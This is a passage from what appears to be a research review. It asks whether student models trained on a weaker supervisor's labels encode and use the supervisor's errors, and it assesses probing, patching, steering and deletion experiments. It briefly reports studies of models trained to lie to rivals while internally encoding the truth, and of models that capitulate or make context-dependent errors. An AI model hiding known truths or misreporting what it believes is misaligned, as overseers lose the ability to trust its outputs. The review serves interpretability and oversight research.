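| Chosen by alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Highest by alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest by sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Deleting the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output more than deleting the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. It also removed more of the activations' length (13.9% against 5.7%), so the size of the edit does not explain why fewer answers flipped. The best set of features came from an automated search that considered both alignment with the probe and how active each feature was, so the probe did contain useful information about which features matter.

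Deleting the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model uses, in this report's sense, some of the information along that direction. This doesn't show that the model uses everything the probe reads there, and a probe for supervisor knowledge could easily have the same problem.

In a test of 800 statements, deleting truth-related features flipped 90 of the model's answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the deletions did not make the model honest. Deleting more features did not always flip more answers. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features deleted and fell to 10% with 126, because the later deletions pushed the answer back the other way. The main results come from one probe and one layer of one model, so the percentages may not hold in other settings.

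Decodability and sensitivity may also diverge during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 concepts through 19 stages of training in two small language models. Decodability usually kept rising, while the sensitivity of the training loss to the directions encoding a concept often peaked early and then fell. However, Wang and colleagues measured gradients and did not intervene on the concepts. This calls for caution because, in the Gemma results, the features with the highest gradients were among the least effective to delete.

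### When the edit creates the effect

Patching along a direction can also produce an effect that the model never produces itself. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies a number *x* from input to output. It computes three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The first hidden number has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect, but it is always 0. The third carries *x* to the output.

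Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1), and the researcher patches in activations from an input of 5, which are (5, 0, 5). Replacing both of the first two numbers gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. But patching only along the diagonal direction between them gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch adds part of the difference in the first number, which the network ignores, to the second, which is normally 0. The result therefore wrongly suggests that this direction carries the input to the output.

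Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The correct next word is the name that appears only once. The model partly relies on which name came first, and the researchers used a training procedure to search for a direction encoding that order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% makes the two names equally likely, and a negative figure means the preference grew.

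| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in one MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

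An MLP layer is one of the processing steps in a transformer, and the residual stream is the running total to which every step adds its output. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that does not affect later computation, at least for this task. In the MLP layer, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole layer has no useful effect. In the residual stream, all three patches work. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the MLP layer is an illusion and the one in the residual stream is genuine. They also found effective directions after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect does not depend on anything the layer has learned.

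Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion". They consider such effects genuine facts about the network's geometry, and they argue that the test for illusions also rejects sound explanations. In the tiny network, for example, the third number does carry the signal, but when they remove the disconnected part of its direction, patching along the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

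That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it, as the patching formula requires, brings the output to 5. But the illusory direction then also gives 5, because the two directions are identical without their disconnected parts. The test therefore fails to single out the illusory direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the tiny network, since rotating its hidden numbers would give the illusory direction the role of the third. They argue that real models are different, because a similar rotation would have to mix components with different functions.

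Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a null result, and they point out that the preference measure can move a lot without changing an answer. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the model still gives the same name. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection by arguing that several components often contribute to an answer, so a consistent shift from one of them matters even if it is too small to flip the answer alone.

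Researchers mostly agree on what the MLP layer normally does. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, got similar results, and concluded that the layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The remaining question is how to interpret an effect that only the edit produces. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses a swap of the whole activation as the baseline, because that swap leaves the dormant part unchanged. By that standard, even patching along the direction in the residual stream overstates the model's normal behaviour, since it flips more answers than swapping the entire stream. The paper also shows that checking the size of an edit is not enough, because a patch along one direction can activate a dormant pathway even though it is never longer than the natural difference between the two inputs.

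If intervening along a learned direction makes a student give its supervisor's answers but swapping the whole activation does not, the result is poor evidence that the student currently uses supervisor knowledge. It may still reveal a pathway that a later change to the model could activate.

### Measuring what an edit changed

Canby and colleagues propose checking an edit before looking at its effect on the answers. They train separate validation probes on different data from the probes that guide the edit, and use them to calculate two scores. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target property. Selectivity measures how little it changed other properties. For an edit meant to set the target to a new value,

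$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*), \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{Q}, Q)}{m}$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the validation probe's prediction for the target after the edit, and $P^*$ assigns all probability to the new value. *Q* and $\hat{Q}$ are the predictions for another property before and after the edit. The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and *m* is the largest possible distance. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either is low. This matters because an edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but leaves the target unchanged.

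For example, suppose an edit is meant to change the supervisor's label from no to yes, and a validation probe then gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. Suppose the edit also lowers another probe's probability that the true answer is yes from 0.8 to 0.6. The largest possible change is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, and reliability is about 0.82. Whether that is good enough depends on how sensitive the student's answers are to the truth, because if they are very sensitive, the small unintended change could account for every flipped answer.

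Canby and colleagues applied these scores to BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", for example, an edit to the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", should leave the number of "keys" unchanged. None of the methods they tested was reliable in every layer. Edits that set a new value were more reliable in all layers than edits that removed the information, and the more reliable methods had larger effects on the model's answers. Linear edits worked better in later layers and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. Davies and Khakzar point out that more powerful edits may change the target more completely but also cause more unintended changes to other information.

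These findings come from one older model and a task with two properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) extends the scores to newer models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It reports perfect completeness for its own method, and higher reliability than three older methods on all but one set of test sentences. However, a validation probe can confirm that an edit changed what is decodable, but later layers of the model may read the information differently.

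### Controls for a test of supervisor knowledge

Testing a student is hard mainly because the supervisor's labels are mostly correct, so the truth usually predicts the label. Canby and colleagues faced a similar problem with the two nouns, and trained their validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the number of one noun did not predict the number of the other. The same approach works for the toy supervisor. We can keep all 200 questions it got wrong and a matching 200 it got right, with yes and no equally common in each group. The truth does not predict the label on these 400 questions, so repeated removal would delete *s* and stop, leaving *t* and the student's answers intact. With real questions, the two groups should also match in difficulty.

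Researchers should use some of these questions to find the direction and others to measure its effect. Wu and colleagues criticise a factual recall experiment by Makelov and colleagues for training each direction on a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. As with probes, the risk of overfitting is high when there are only 200 errors to learn from.

The real edit needs to be compared with edits along random directions, matched in the number of directions and the size of the change. A stricter comparison, as for probes, edits a direction that encodes the labels of a different weak model, which should change the student's answers less often than the real edit does. Swapping the whole activation between questions with the same true answer but different supervisor labels also helps check that the effect doesn't come from dormant pathways.

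The answers the student gives after the edit also matter. If the direction encodes a label, pushing towards "yes" and towards "no" should have opposite effects, whereas general damage would tend to have the same effect both ways. Questions with more than two options provide a better test. Suppose a question has four options, and before the edit the student is right and the supervisor is wrong. If the wrong options are equally tempting, a damaged student that errs would choose the supervisor's wrong answer about a third of the time. An edit that brings the supervisor's knowledge into use should produce that answer more often. Since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, the rate after random edits is a safer baseline than a third.

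## If an intervention changes no answer, is the information idle?

A student may still use the supervisor's label even if removing it from the student's activations, with all of these controls applied, changes no answer. Another part of the network may compensate for the edit, the effect may be too small to change an answer, two effects may cancel out, or the label may affect an output that nobody measured. The edit may also have targeted the wrong place or the wrong direction.

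### Another part of the network compensates

A student model could store its supervisor's label twice, as *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, and answer by the sign of their sum. It would then copy its supervisor on every question. Setting either number to 0 would change no answers, because the other still has the same sign. Testing each number separately would therefore suggest that both are idle, although nothing else determines the answers. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls this overdetermination and argues that standard interventions systematically miss such causes.

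Later layers can also offset part of an edit's effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original top answer. A later attention layer could contribute more than before, and late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's score, lowered it by less. At the middle layers, where this self-repair was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so an edit that directly removed 10 points would lower the final score by only about 3.

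McGrath and colleagues distinguish an edit's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component is held at its original value, while the total effect also includes the changes in those components. Unchanged answers are evidence only about the total effect. The other components compensated only partly for the removal, a response called self-repair, so a sensitive enough measurement should still detect an effect. But they warn that the model is more likely to be robust to the removal of more important components. Their evidence concerns whole layers of one model, and the response to editing a single direction may differ.

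### The score moves but the answer does not

The toy student that answers by the sign of *t* + *s*/2 gives some weight to the supervisor's label. When *t* and *s* are both +1, its score is 1.5. Flipping *s* lowers the score to 0.5, so the answer is still "yes". But if a logistic function turns the score into a probability, the probability of "yes" falls from 82% to 62%, which counting changed answers would miss.

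The probability may also barely move if the student already gives one answer a probability close to 1. With two possible answers, a small change δ in the log-odds changes the probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. The change is about 0.25δ when *p* is 0.5 and 0.0099δ when *p* is 0.99, which is about 25 times smaller.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a more general version. For a small edit, the change in the probability of words that express a concept is the product of three factors:

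- capacity, or how much the edit changes the model's output scores at all;
- responsiveness, or how much room the context leaves for the concept's probability to change;
- alignment, or how well the change in scores favours the concept's words over others.

In tests on four language models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of an edit by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. All three factors depend on the context, so the same edit can fail on one question and work on another.

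The strength of the edit also matters, because a null result at one strength may not hold at another. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to play a game in which they see a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but lie to a rival. A linear probe could read the true bit perfectly even when the model lied. Pushing a 14-billion-parameter model's activations along the probe's direction by about their own length produced no truthful answers to rivals. Pushing them twice as far produced truthful answers in 57% of the games where the bit was 1. Edits this large take the model far from its normal state, so the second result is poor evidence that the model ordinarily uses this direction.

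### Two influences cancel

Suppose one layer adds 2*s* to the student's score and a later layer subtracts 2*s*, making the score *t* + 2*s* − 2*s*. Removing *s* before both layers changes nothing, because it removes both the addition and the subtraction. Blocking only the later layer leaves *t* + 2*s*, and the student then gives its supervisor's answer every time.

Mueller illustrates this kind of structure with a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and survives. He would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so his survival does not depend on the boulder.

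Partial cancellation is common in language models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to push in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite). The size of the next layer's correction was also roughly proportional to the previous layer's contribution. An edit that strengthens one layer's contribution may therefore lose some of its effect at the next layer. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering often requires extreme pushes.

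Effects can also cancel across questions. If an edit makes 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 20 answers changed. Researchers should therefore compare answers question by question.

### The effect appears in another output

A student might answer according to *t* but report high confidence only when *t* and *s* agree. It would then be confident on the 800 questions its supervisor got right and unsure on the other 200. Flipping *s* would reverse every confidence report without changing any answer.

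Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three language models towards "unknown" on factual questions. When the models' wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, steering made them decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often. When the models kept repeating the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Steering rarely corrected a wrong answer, even on questions that the model had answered correctly in another attempt, so a test that counted only corrected answers would have shown almost no effect.

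An effect may also appear later in the text. Shafran and Geva add up effects over several later words, because some directions may influence those words without directly affecting the next one. An edit could leave a student's "yes" unchanged but change the explanation that follows it.

### The edit is in the wrong place

Huang and Chang's object-counting model shows how much the location of an edit can matter. They fine-tuned the 12-layer model on 750 images, with one to ten shapes each, until it counted perfectly on those and on 250 test images. The table gives results for the summary as well as the patches. Its last column covers copying activations between images with different counts.

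| Activations | Layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does copying them change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch containing a shape | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Patch containing a shape | Final | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Middle | About 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Final | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

If Huang and Chang had edited only the middle layers, the count in the summary would have looked unused, but in the final layers the summary determines the answer. They tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still writing information from the patches into the summary, which would overwrite or outweigh anything copied there. The patches seem to carry only part of the count at this stage. For example, copying one shape's activations from a four-shape image into a one-shape image raised the answer to two, but never to four.

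The null result for the final patches is harder to interpret. The model's readout uses only the summary, so the patches cannot affect the answer after the last layer, and no experiment is needed to show this. A layer or two earlier, information can still pass from the patches to the summary. But the background patches also encode the count by then, so they might compensate when researchers replace only the patches that contain shapes.

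Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer language models on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. The nesting can also be described by depth, the number of brackets currently open, and distance, how far apart two brackets are in the tree that represents the nesting.

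Probes could decode all three properties, though not equally well. They identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy, while their predictions of depth and distance had correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 with the true values. The effects of intervening differed much more. Removing the depth information did not reduce accuracy on harder versions of the task. The table shows the results for distance and for blocking attention to the top of the stack.

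| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Same edit at random |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.0 points | −19.7 points |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −1.5 points | −48.5 points |
| Remove 16 distance directions | −31.6 points | −62.5 points |
| Block attention to the top of the stack | −96.7 points | −1.4 points |

The last row comes from the harder versions of the task, so its size is not directly comparable with the others. Even so, the models clearly depend on attention to the right bracket, while the directions for depth and distance look unimportant.

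A further test did show an effect. The attention step computes two sets of vectors, queries and keys, from the activations and compares them to set how much attention each position gets. Removing the probes' directions from the queries and keys reduced attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, from about 0.98. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attention probably does use the information. One likely reason for the earlier null result is that their probes read the activations after the last layer, when the attention step is already complete. However, they give no comparison with random directions for this test. The test removed 8 to 32 of the models' 64 dimensions, so general damage might explain part of the drop.

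They also found clear compensation in a second task, which required matching a verb to its subject. In three of four trained models, blocking one attention link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth model also carried information about the subject through the first layer, so its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both links.

### The probe's direction is the wrong one to push

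Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compares reading and steering over the course of training. Xun used Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout their training. The study tested six models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000, on four kinds of task. In each case, Xun trained a linear probe to read a target property, then pushed the activations along the probe's direction. Xun compared the effect on the model's score for the designated answer with the effect of random pushes of the same size.

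The probes scored an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 on. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect of steering along the probe's direction was indistinguishable from that of steering in a random direction. Of the other five, four lowered the score for the designated answer and one raised it. About two such results would occur by chance if the combinations were independent, so these five are weak evidence of a systematic effect.

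Meanwhile, the models' output scores alone came to distinguish the correct label better. In Xun's measurements, the 12-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose from 0.524, barely better than guessing, to 0.909. Some internal activations must carry this information to the output, so the null results can't mean that everything the network encodes about the target is idle.

Xun's explanation is that later layers increasingly ignore the component the probe reads. That may be right, but the test could also have missed small effects. In the two largest models, a typical push in a random direction changed the answer score by about 0.03, roughly twice the largest change from a push of any size along the probe's direction. The measured effect is also an average over test items, so opposite effects could cancel.

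Xun preregistered two hypotheses about when steering begins to work, one about model size and one about training time, and the results for both were indeterminate. The estimated slope for model size was +0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to +0.87, and for training time, only three of the six models showed a clear trend. The claim that information becomes readable before it becomes causal therefore describes these results but is not a confirmed prediction. A replication on two models from another family gave results in the same direction, but the evidence is weak by Xun's own criteria.

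Intervening along a probe's direction can leave every answer unchanged even if the information completely determines the answer. Suppose a student's activations are two numbers, *a* = *s* + *n* and *b* = *n*, where *s* is the supervisor's answer, coded as +1 or −1, and *n* is random noise between −0.4 and 0.4. The student answers by the sign of *a* + *b* = *s* + 2*n*. Since 2*n* is always smaller than 1 in size, the student always gives its supervisor's answer.

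The best linear probe subtracts *b* from *a*, which cancels the noise and recovers *s* exactly. Steering along the probe's direction raises *a* and lowers *b* by the same amount. Their sum stays the same, so steering at any strength changes no answer. Deleting the direction replaces both numbers with their average, which also leaves the sum unchanged. But lowering *a* alone by 2 turns every "yes" into "no", and so does replacing both numbers with those from a question the supervisor answered "no".

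The best direction for a probe depends on the noise it needs to cancel as well as on the property it reads. To test this, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from one that corrects for this noise to the difference between the average activations for two labels. They steered models along each direction, matching the strengths by how much each push disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages than the best direction for probing was. Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that strongly affect the output. These probes steered 17% to 118% better, depending on the model, while their accuracy at detecting concepts fell by only 3%.

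A poor estimate of the direction can also produce a null result. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions associated with a model giving in and changing its answer. Removing the directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although even the score of 0.632 was statistically significant. Removing one whose probe scored 0.778 reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. With only three directions, this is weak evidence that better probes find more influential directions.

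### What a null result does show

A null result can put a limit on how often an edit changes answers. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no changes in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Jayabahu reports that, in another model, small pushes along the probe's direction made none of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. This limits the effect to 0.3 percentage points for each condition tested, but not jointly for all eight. The model was already lying every time, so the test could only detect an increase in truthful answers.

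The same study shows why researchers should check what an edit removed. Deleting the probe's direction left the model's behaviour unchanged, but a new probe could still read the bit perfectly. Removing up to eight directions never reduced the new probe's score to chance. Jayabahu concludes that the unchanged behaviour cannot establish that the information is unused.

For the original toy student, flipping *s* changes none of the 1,000 answers, which puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of changed answers for questions of the same kind. For the 200 questions where the supervisor errs, the limit is 1.5%. These limits apply only to this one edit and to yes/no answers, and they don't cover inputs on which the student might begin to use the label.

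The positive control for probes, a student trained to copy its supervisor's errors, also helps show whether an edit could have worked. Researchers can find the direction in that student by the same method and apply an edit of the same size at the same layer. If its answers change, the null result in the original student is stronger evidence of a real difference between the two students. If its answers don't change, the test cannot detect use of the information even in a student whose training required it.

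## What do students hold that their answers do not show?

If a student repeats its supervisor's mistakes and would not otherwise make them, its answers can show some of what it knows about the supervisor without any probing. Knowledge that never affects the answers is harder to measure. Much of the evidence on both comes from the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues.

### Copied errors

Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. For students trained only on the supervisor's labels, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This held for language tasks, chess puzzles and chatbot preferences, and at every model size.

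To see what such a figure implies, take a supervisor that is right on 80% of a set of two-option questions. If a student matches a share *k* of the supervisor's right answers and a share *c* of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{agreement} = 0.8k + 0.2c, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.8k + 0.2(1 - c)$$

With *k* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.6, the student agrees with its supervisor on 88% of questions and is right on 84%. The student is more accurate than its supervisor, even though it copies most of the supervisor's errors.

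Agreement minus accuracy is 0.2(2*c* − 1), so agreement falls below accuracy only if the student copies fewer than half of the errors. Burns and colleagues saw this in a handful of settings where the confidence loss worked best, with students matching the correct answers more often than the labels they trained on.

Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues found this surprising because the larger students had more capacity to fit the labels and trained on the same objective, with no early stopping. The trend also appeared in the cross-entropy between the student's probabilities and the weak labels, so the larger students were not just ranking the correct answer first while still giving the supervisor's wrong answer a high probability. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least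 with limited data. If so, larger students learn less about their supervisors' errors, but output measurements cannot rule out that the activations encode errors that do not affect the output.

The errors that students copied tended to appear late in training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the end of its first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on chatbot preferences and 15 on language tasks, though finding that peak requires correct labels. Probing the student at several points during training could show whether its activations start to encode the errors before the errors appear in its answers.

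A student can make the same error as its supervisor without copying it, because a hard question can mislead both models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) separated copied errors from independent ones by using a control student trained on correct labels. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 study, and sorted the test questions by which models answered them correctly.

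| Test questions | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong, control student right | 71.9% |
| Supervisor right, control student wrong | 42.2% |

These tasks had two options each in the 2023 study, so a student that is right on 71.9% of the questions in the first row gives its supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. The same base model can answer those questions when it trains on correct labels, so difficulty does not fully explain the errors. Some of them would appear anyway, since no two training runs get exactly the same questions wrong. But the students made these errors even though they trained with the confidence loss, which encourages them to disagree with the supervisor.

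Students repeated a supervisor error that the control student avoided on only about 3% of all questions. On average, the supervisors were right on 79.2% of questions, the students on 82.5% and the control students on 86.3%. Goel and colleagues put the ceiling at 89.2%, for a student that correctly answered every question that either the supervisor or the control student got right. Subtracting the supervisors' 79.2% leaves about 10% of questions that the supervisor got wrong and the control student got right. The student repeated the supervisor's error on roughly 28% of those.

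The second row of the table suggests that a good student does not simply ignore its supervisor. Students answered 42.2% of those questions correctly, although the control student got them all wrong. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that supervisors pass on knowledge the student lacks, though some of these correct answers may again be due to variation between training runs. They also found that students gained more on tasks where the supervisor and the untrained student made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

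Shared errors may be getting harder to interpret. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, students will share more of their supervisors' errors before training starts, and raw agreement will be weaker evidence of what the students learned from the labels.

### Truth that the student does not report

Burns and colleagues also looked inside their students, with a linear probe on the last activations before the output. The experiment has four steps, and the scores are average test accuracies on a subset of the language tasks:

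1. Freeze the base model and train a linear probe on its activations with correct labels. The probe scores 72%.
2. Fine-tune another copy of the whole model on correct labels. It scores 82%, which serves as the ceiling.
3. Fine-tune a third copy on the weak labels alone. This is the student.
4. Freeze the student and train a new linear probe on its activations with correct labels. This probe scores 78%.

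Steps 1 and 4 use the same kind of probe and the same kind of labels, so the probe cannot account for the extra 6 points, which close 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. The gain comes from training on the weak labels, which made the truth easier to read from the activations even though the labels were wrong on many questions.

The 78% probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the student's activations contained correct information that its answers did not show. This resembles a student in the toy example with both *t* and *s* in its activations and a readout that gives *s* too much weight. Training a new readout on correct labels can fix the weighting. Burns and colleagues compare this to Kirichenko and colleagues' (2023) finding that models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but still represented the intended concept well.

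This experiment measures latent truth, not latent supervisor knowledge. The student computes its answers from its activations, so the activations must contain whatever produced the supervisor errors it copies. The experiment doesn't show how much the activations encode about the errors the student avoids, because a truth probe could score 78% whether they encode all of those errors or none.

A direct measurement would use the student from step 3, train the probe to predict the supervisor's labels, and score it only on questions that the supervisor got wrong and the student got right. On those questions the student's answer is always the opposite of the supervisor's label, so a probe that just reads the student's answer would score 0%. The same probe on a control student would give the baseline. Neither the agreement figures nor the 78% can replace this measurement.

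A student's activations cannot gain knowledge from its supervisor if they are kept frozen during training. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise two stronger image models in this way, training only a new linear readout on AlexNet's labels.

| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
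| Larger gap | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students beat their supervisor, AlexNet, although training never changed their activations. Frozen language models gave qualitatively similar results. So a student can improve on its supervisor without storing anything new about the supervisor in its activations. Everything the two students learned about AlexNet's labels is in their readouts, but their activations might already have contained features that predict AlexNet's errors, such as how blurred an image is.

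*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested students that started from hundreds of pretraining snapshots of two families of language models. Students from early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors, but students from later ones succeeded, and the transition was fairly sharp. The gains correlated with how far the base model encodes concepts as linear directions in its activations. This fits the probe experiment, where the representation of truth was already partly linear and became more so. But it is a correlation, and it again concerns the intended concepts, not the supervisor's mistakes.

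### Errors that are easy to imitate

A student can have unused knowledge about its supervisor only if it can predict the supervisor's errors but does not repeat them. How likely this is depends on how hard the errors are to imitate, which Burns and colleagues varied in three sets of synthetic tests.

In the first experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a model's activations for a set of science questions. The supervisors were classifiers that used only some of the features, so a student that used all of them could copy any supervisor. The supervisors were trained on 10,000 questions and then labeled another 13,000 for the students. The students were hardly more accurate than the supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. Burns and colleagues then made equally accurate labels by flipping correct labels at random. Students trained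 on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

A third set of labels combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was roughly as accurate as the original supervisor, so it removed the noise and kept the systematic errors.

A student may memorise its supervisor's random errors on the training questions, but nothing about a new question predicts whether its label would be randomly flipped, so no probe could decode this from the student's activations. A student can learn systematic errors, however, and in this test it learned and used them.

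The second set of tests held the supervisor's error rate fixed but changed which questions it got wrong. One version put all the errors on the longest prompts, and another put them on the questions where a strong model was least confident. Students' results varied widely even though the labels were equally accurate. They quickly learned the pattern of errors on long prompts. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's errors, they often improved for a while and then began to learn the errors, as in the main experiments.

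In the third test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's labels trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to every prompt. The sentence stated the supervisor's label as the writer's own opinion and asked what the model thought. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

Any model that can read the prompt has the supervisor's label in its activations here, so the label is guaranteed to be decodable. After ordinary training, students also used the label almost fully, which counts against the idea that students by default learn their supervisor's errors without using them. Students repeated errors that were easy to predict, while random errors gave them nothing to carry over to new questions. Students seem more likely to hold unused knowledge of the supervisor when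 its errors are moderately hard to predict, or when something else in training discourages them from using what they can predict. But these tests measured only answers, so how often students hold unused knowledge of moderately hard-to-predict errors remains a guess.

For the linear students that Li and Cai study, the errors that are easy to imitate are the ones their features can express. But the part of the supervisor's prediction that such a student drops may have been right. In one of Li and Cai's examples, *u*, *z* and *v* are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and the supervisor predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can express only *u* and *z*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. The average squared errors depend on what the truth is:

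| | Truth is ½*u* + *v* | Truth is −½*u* − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |

In the first case, dropping *v* makes the student worse than its supervisor, and in the second it makes the student better. The supervisor's predictions are the same in both cases, as are the student's, so unlabelled data cannot distinguish the cases. A student's disagreement with its supervisor is therefore not evidence that it has filtered out an error. Distinguishing the cases requires at least a few correct labels. Probing requires them too, because a researcher needs to know where the supervisor is wrong before testing whether the student encodes that information.

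Yao and colleagues analyse a simplified nonlinear student and find a similar limit. If *d* is the student's distance from the truth, then near the truth the pull of training towards it is at least

$$\mu d^2 - \varphi d$$

where *μ* describes how strongly correct labels would pull and *φ* is a limit on how far the supervisor's bias can distort that pull. The expression is positive as long as *d* is larger than *φ*/*μ*. Training therefore brings the student closer at first, but the guarantee runs out at a distance set by the supervisor's bias. That matches the early rise in accuracy in the 2023 experiments. It doesn't by itself explain the later fall, and the theory is about where the student's predictions end up, so it leaves open whether errors outside those predictions persist in the activations.

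### The wrong label behind a right answer

The nearest evidence on hidden supervisor knowledge comes from models deliberately trained on two sets of labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models to judge statements correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. On addition, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he judges "3 + 29 = 42" true and "3 + 29 = 32" false. On product reviews, Bob's judgement depends on whether the text contains one of 2,000 positive words, a shortcut a real weak supervisor might take. The study covers 12 datasets and eight base models, for 96 quirky models in total.

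Before running the experiments, Mallen and Belrose set out three possibilities for what such a model encodes:

- **Context-dependent knowledge.** The model encodes Alice's judgement only when the prompt mentions Alice, and Bob's only when it mentions Bob.
- **Context-independent knowledge.** The model encodes both judgements whichever name appears.
- **The "chameleon" hypothesis.** The model always encodes the truth, or the view of some typical person, and adjusts its output to suit the name.

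They acknowledge that a real model could mix these. Under the chameleon hypothesis, a student that answers truthfully would not encode a hidden error, while a model with context-independent knowledge would still encode Bob's label when it answers for Alice.

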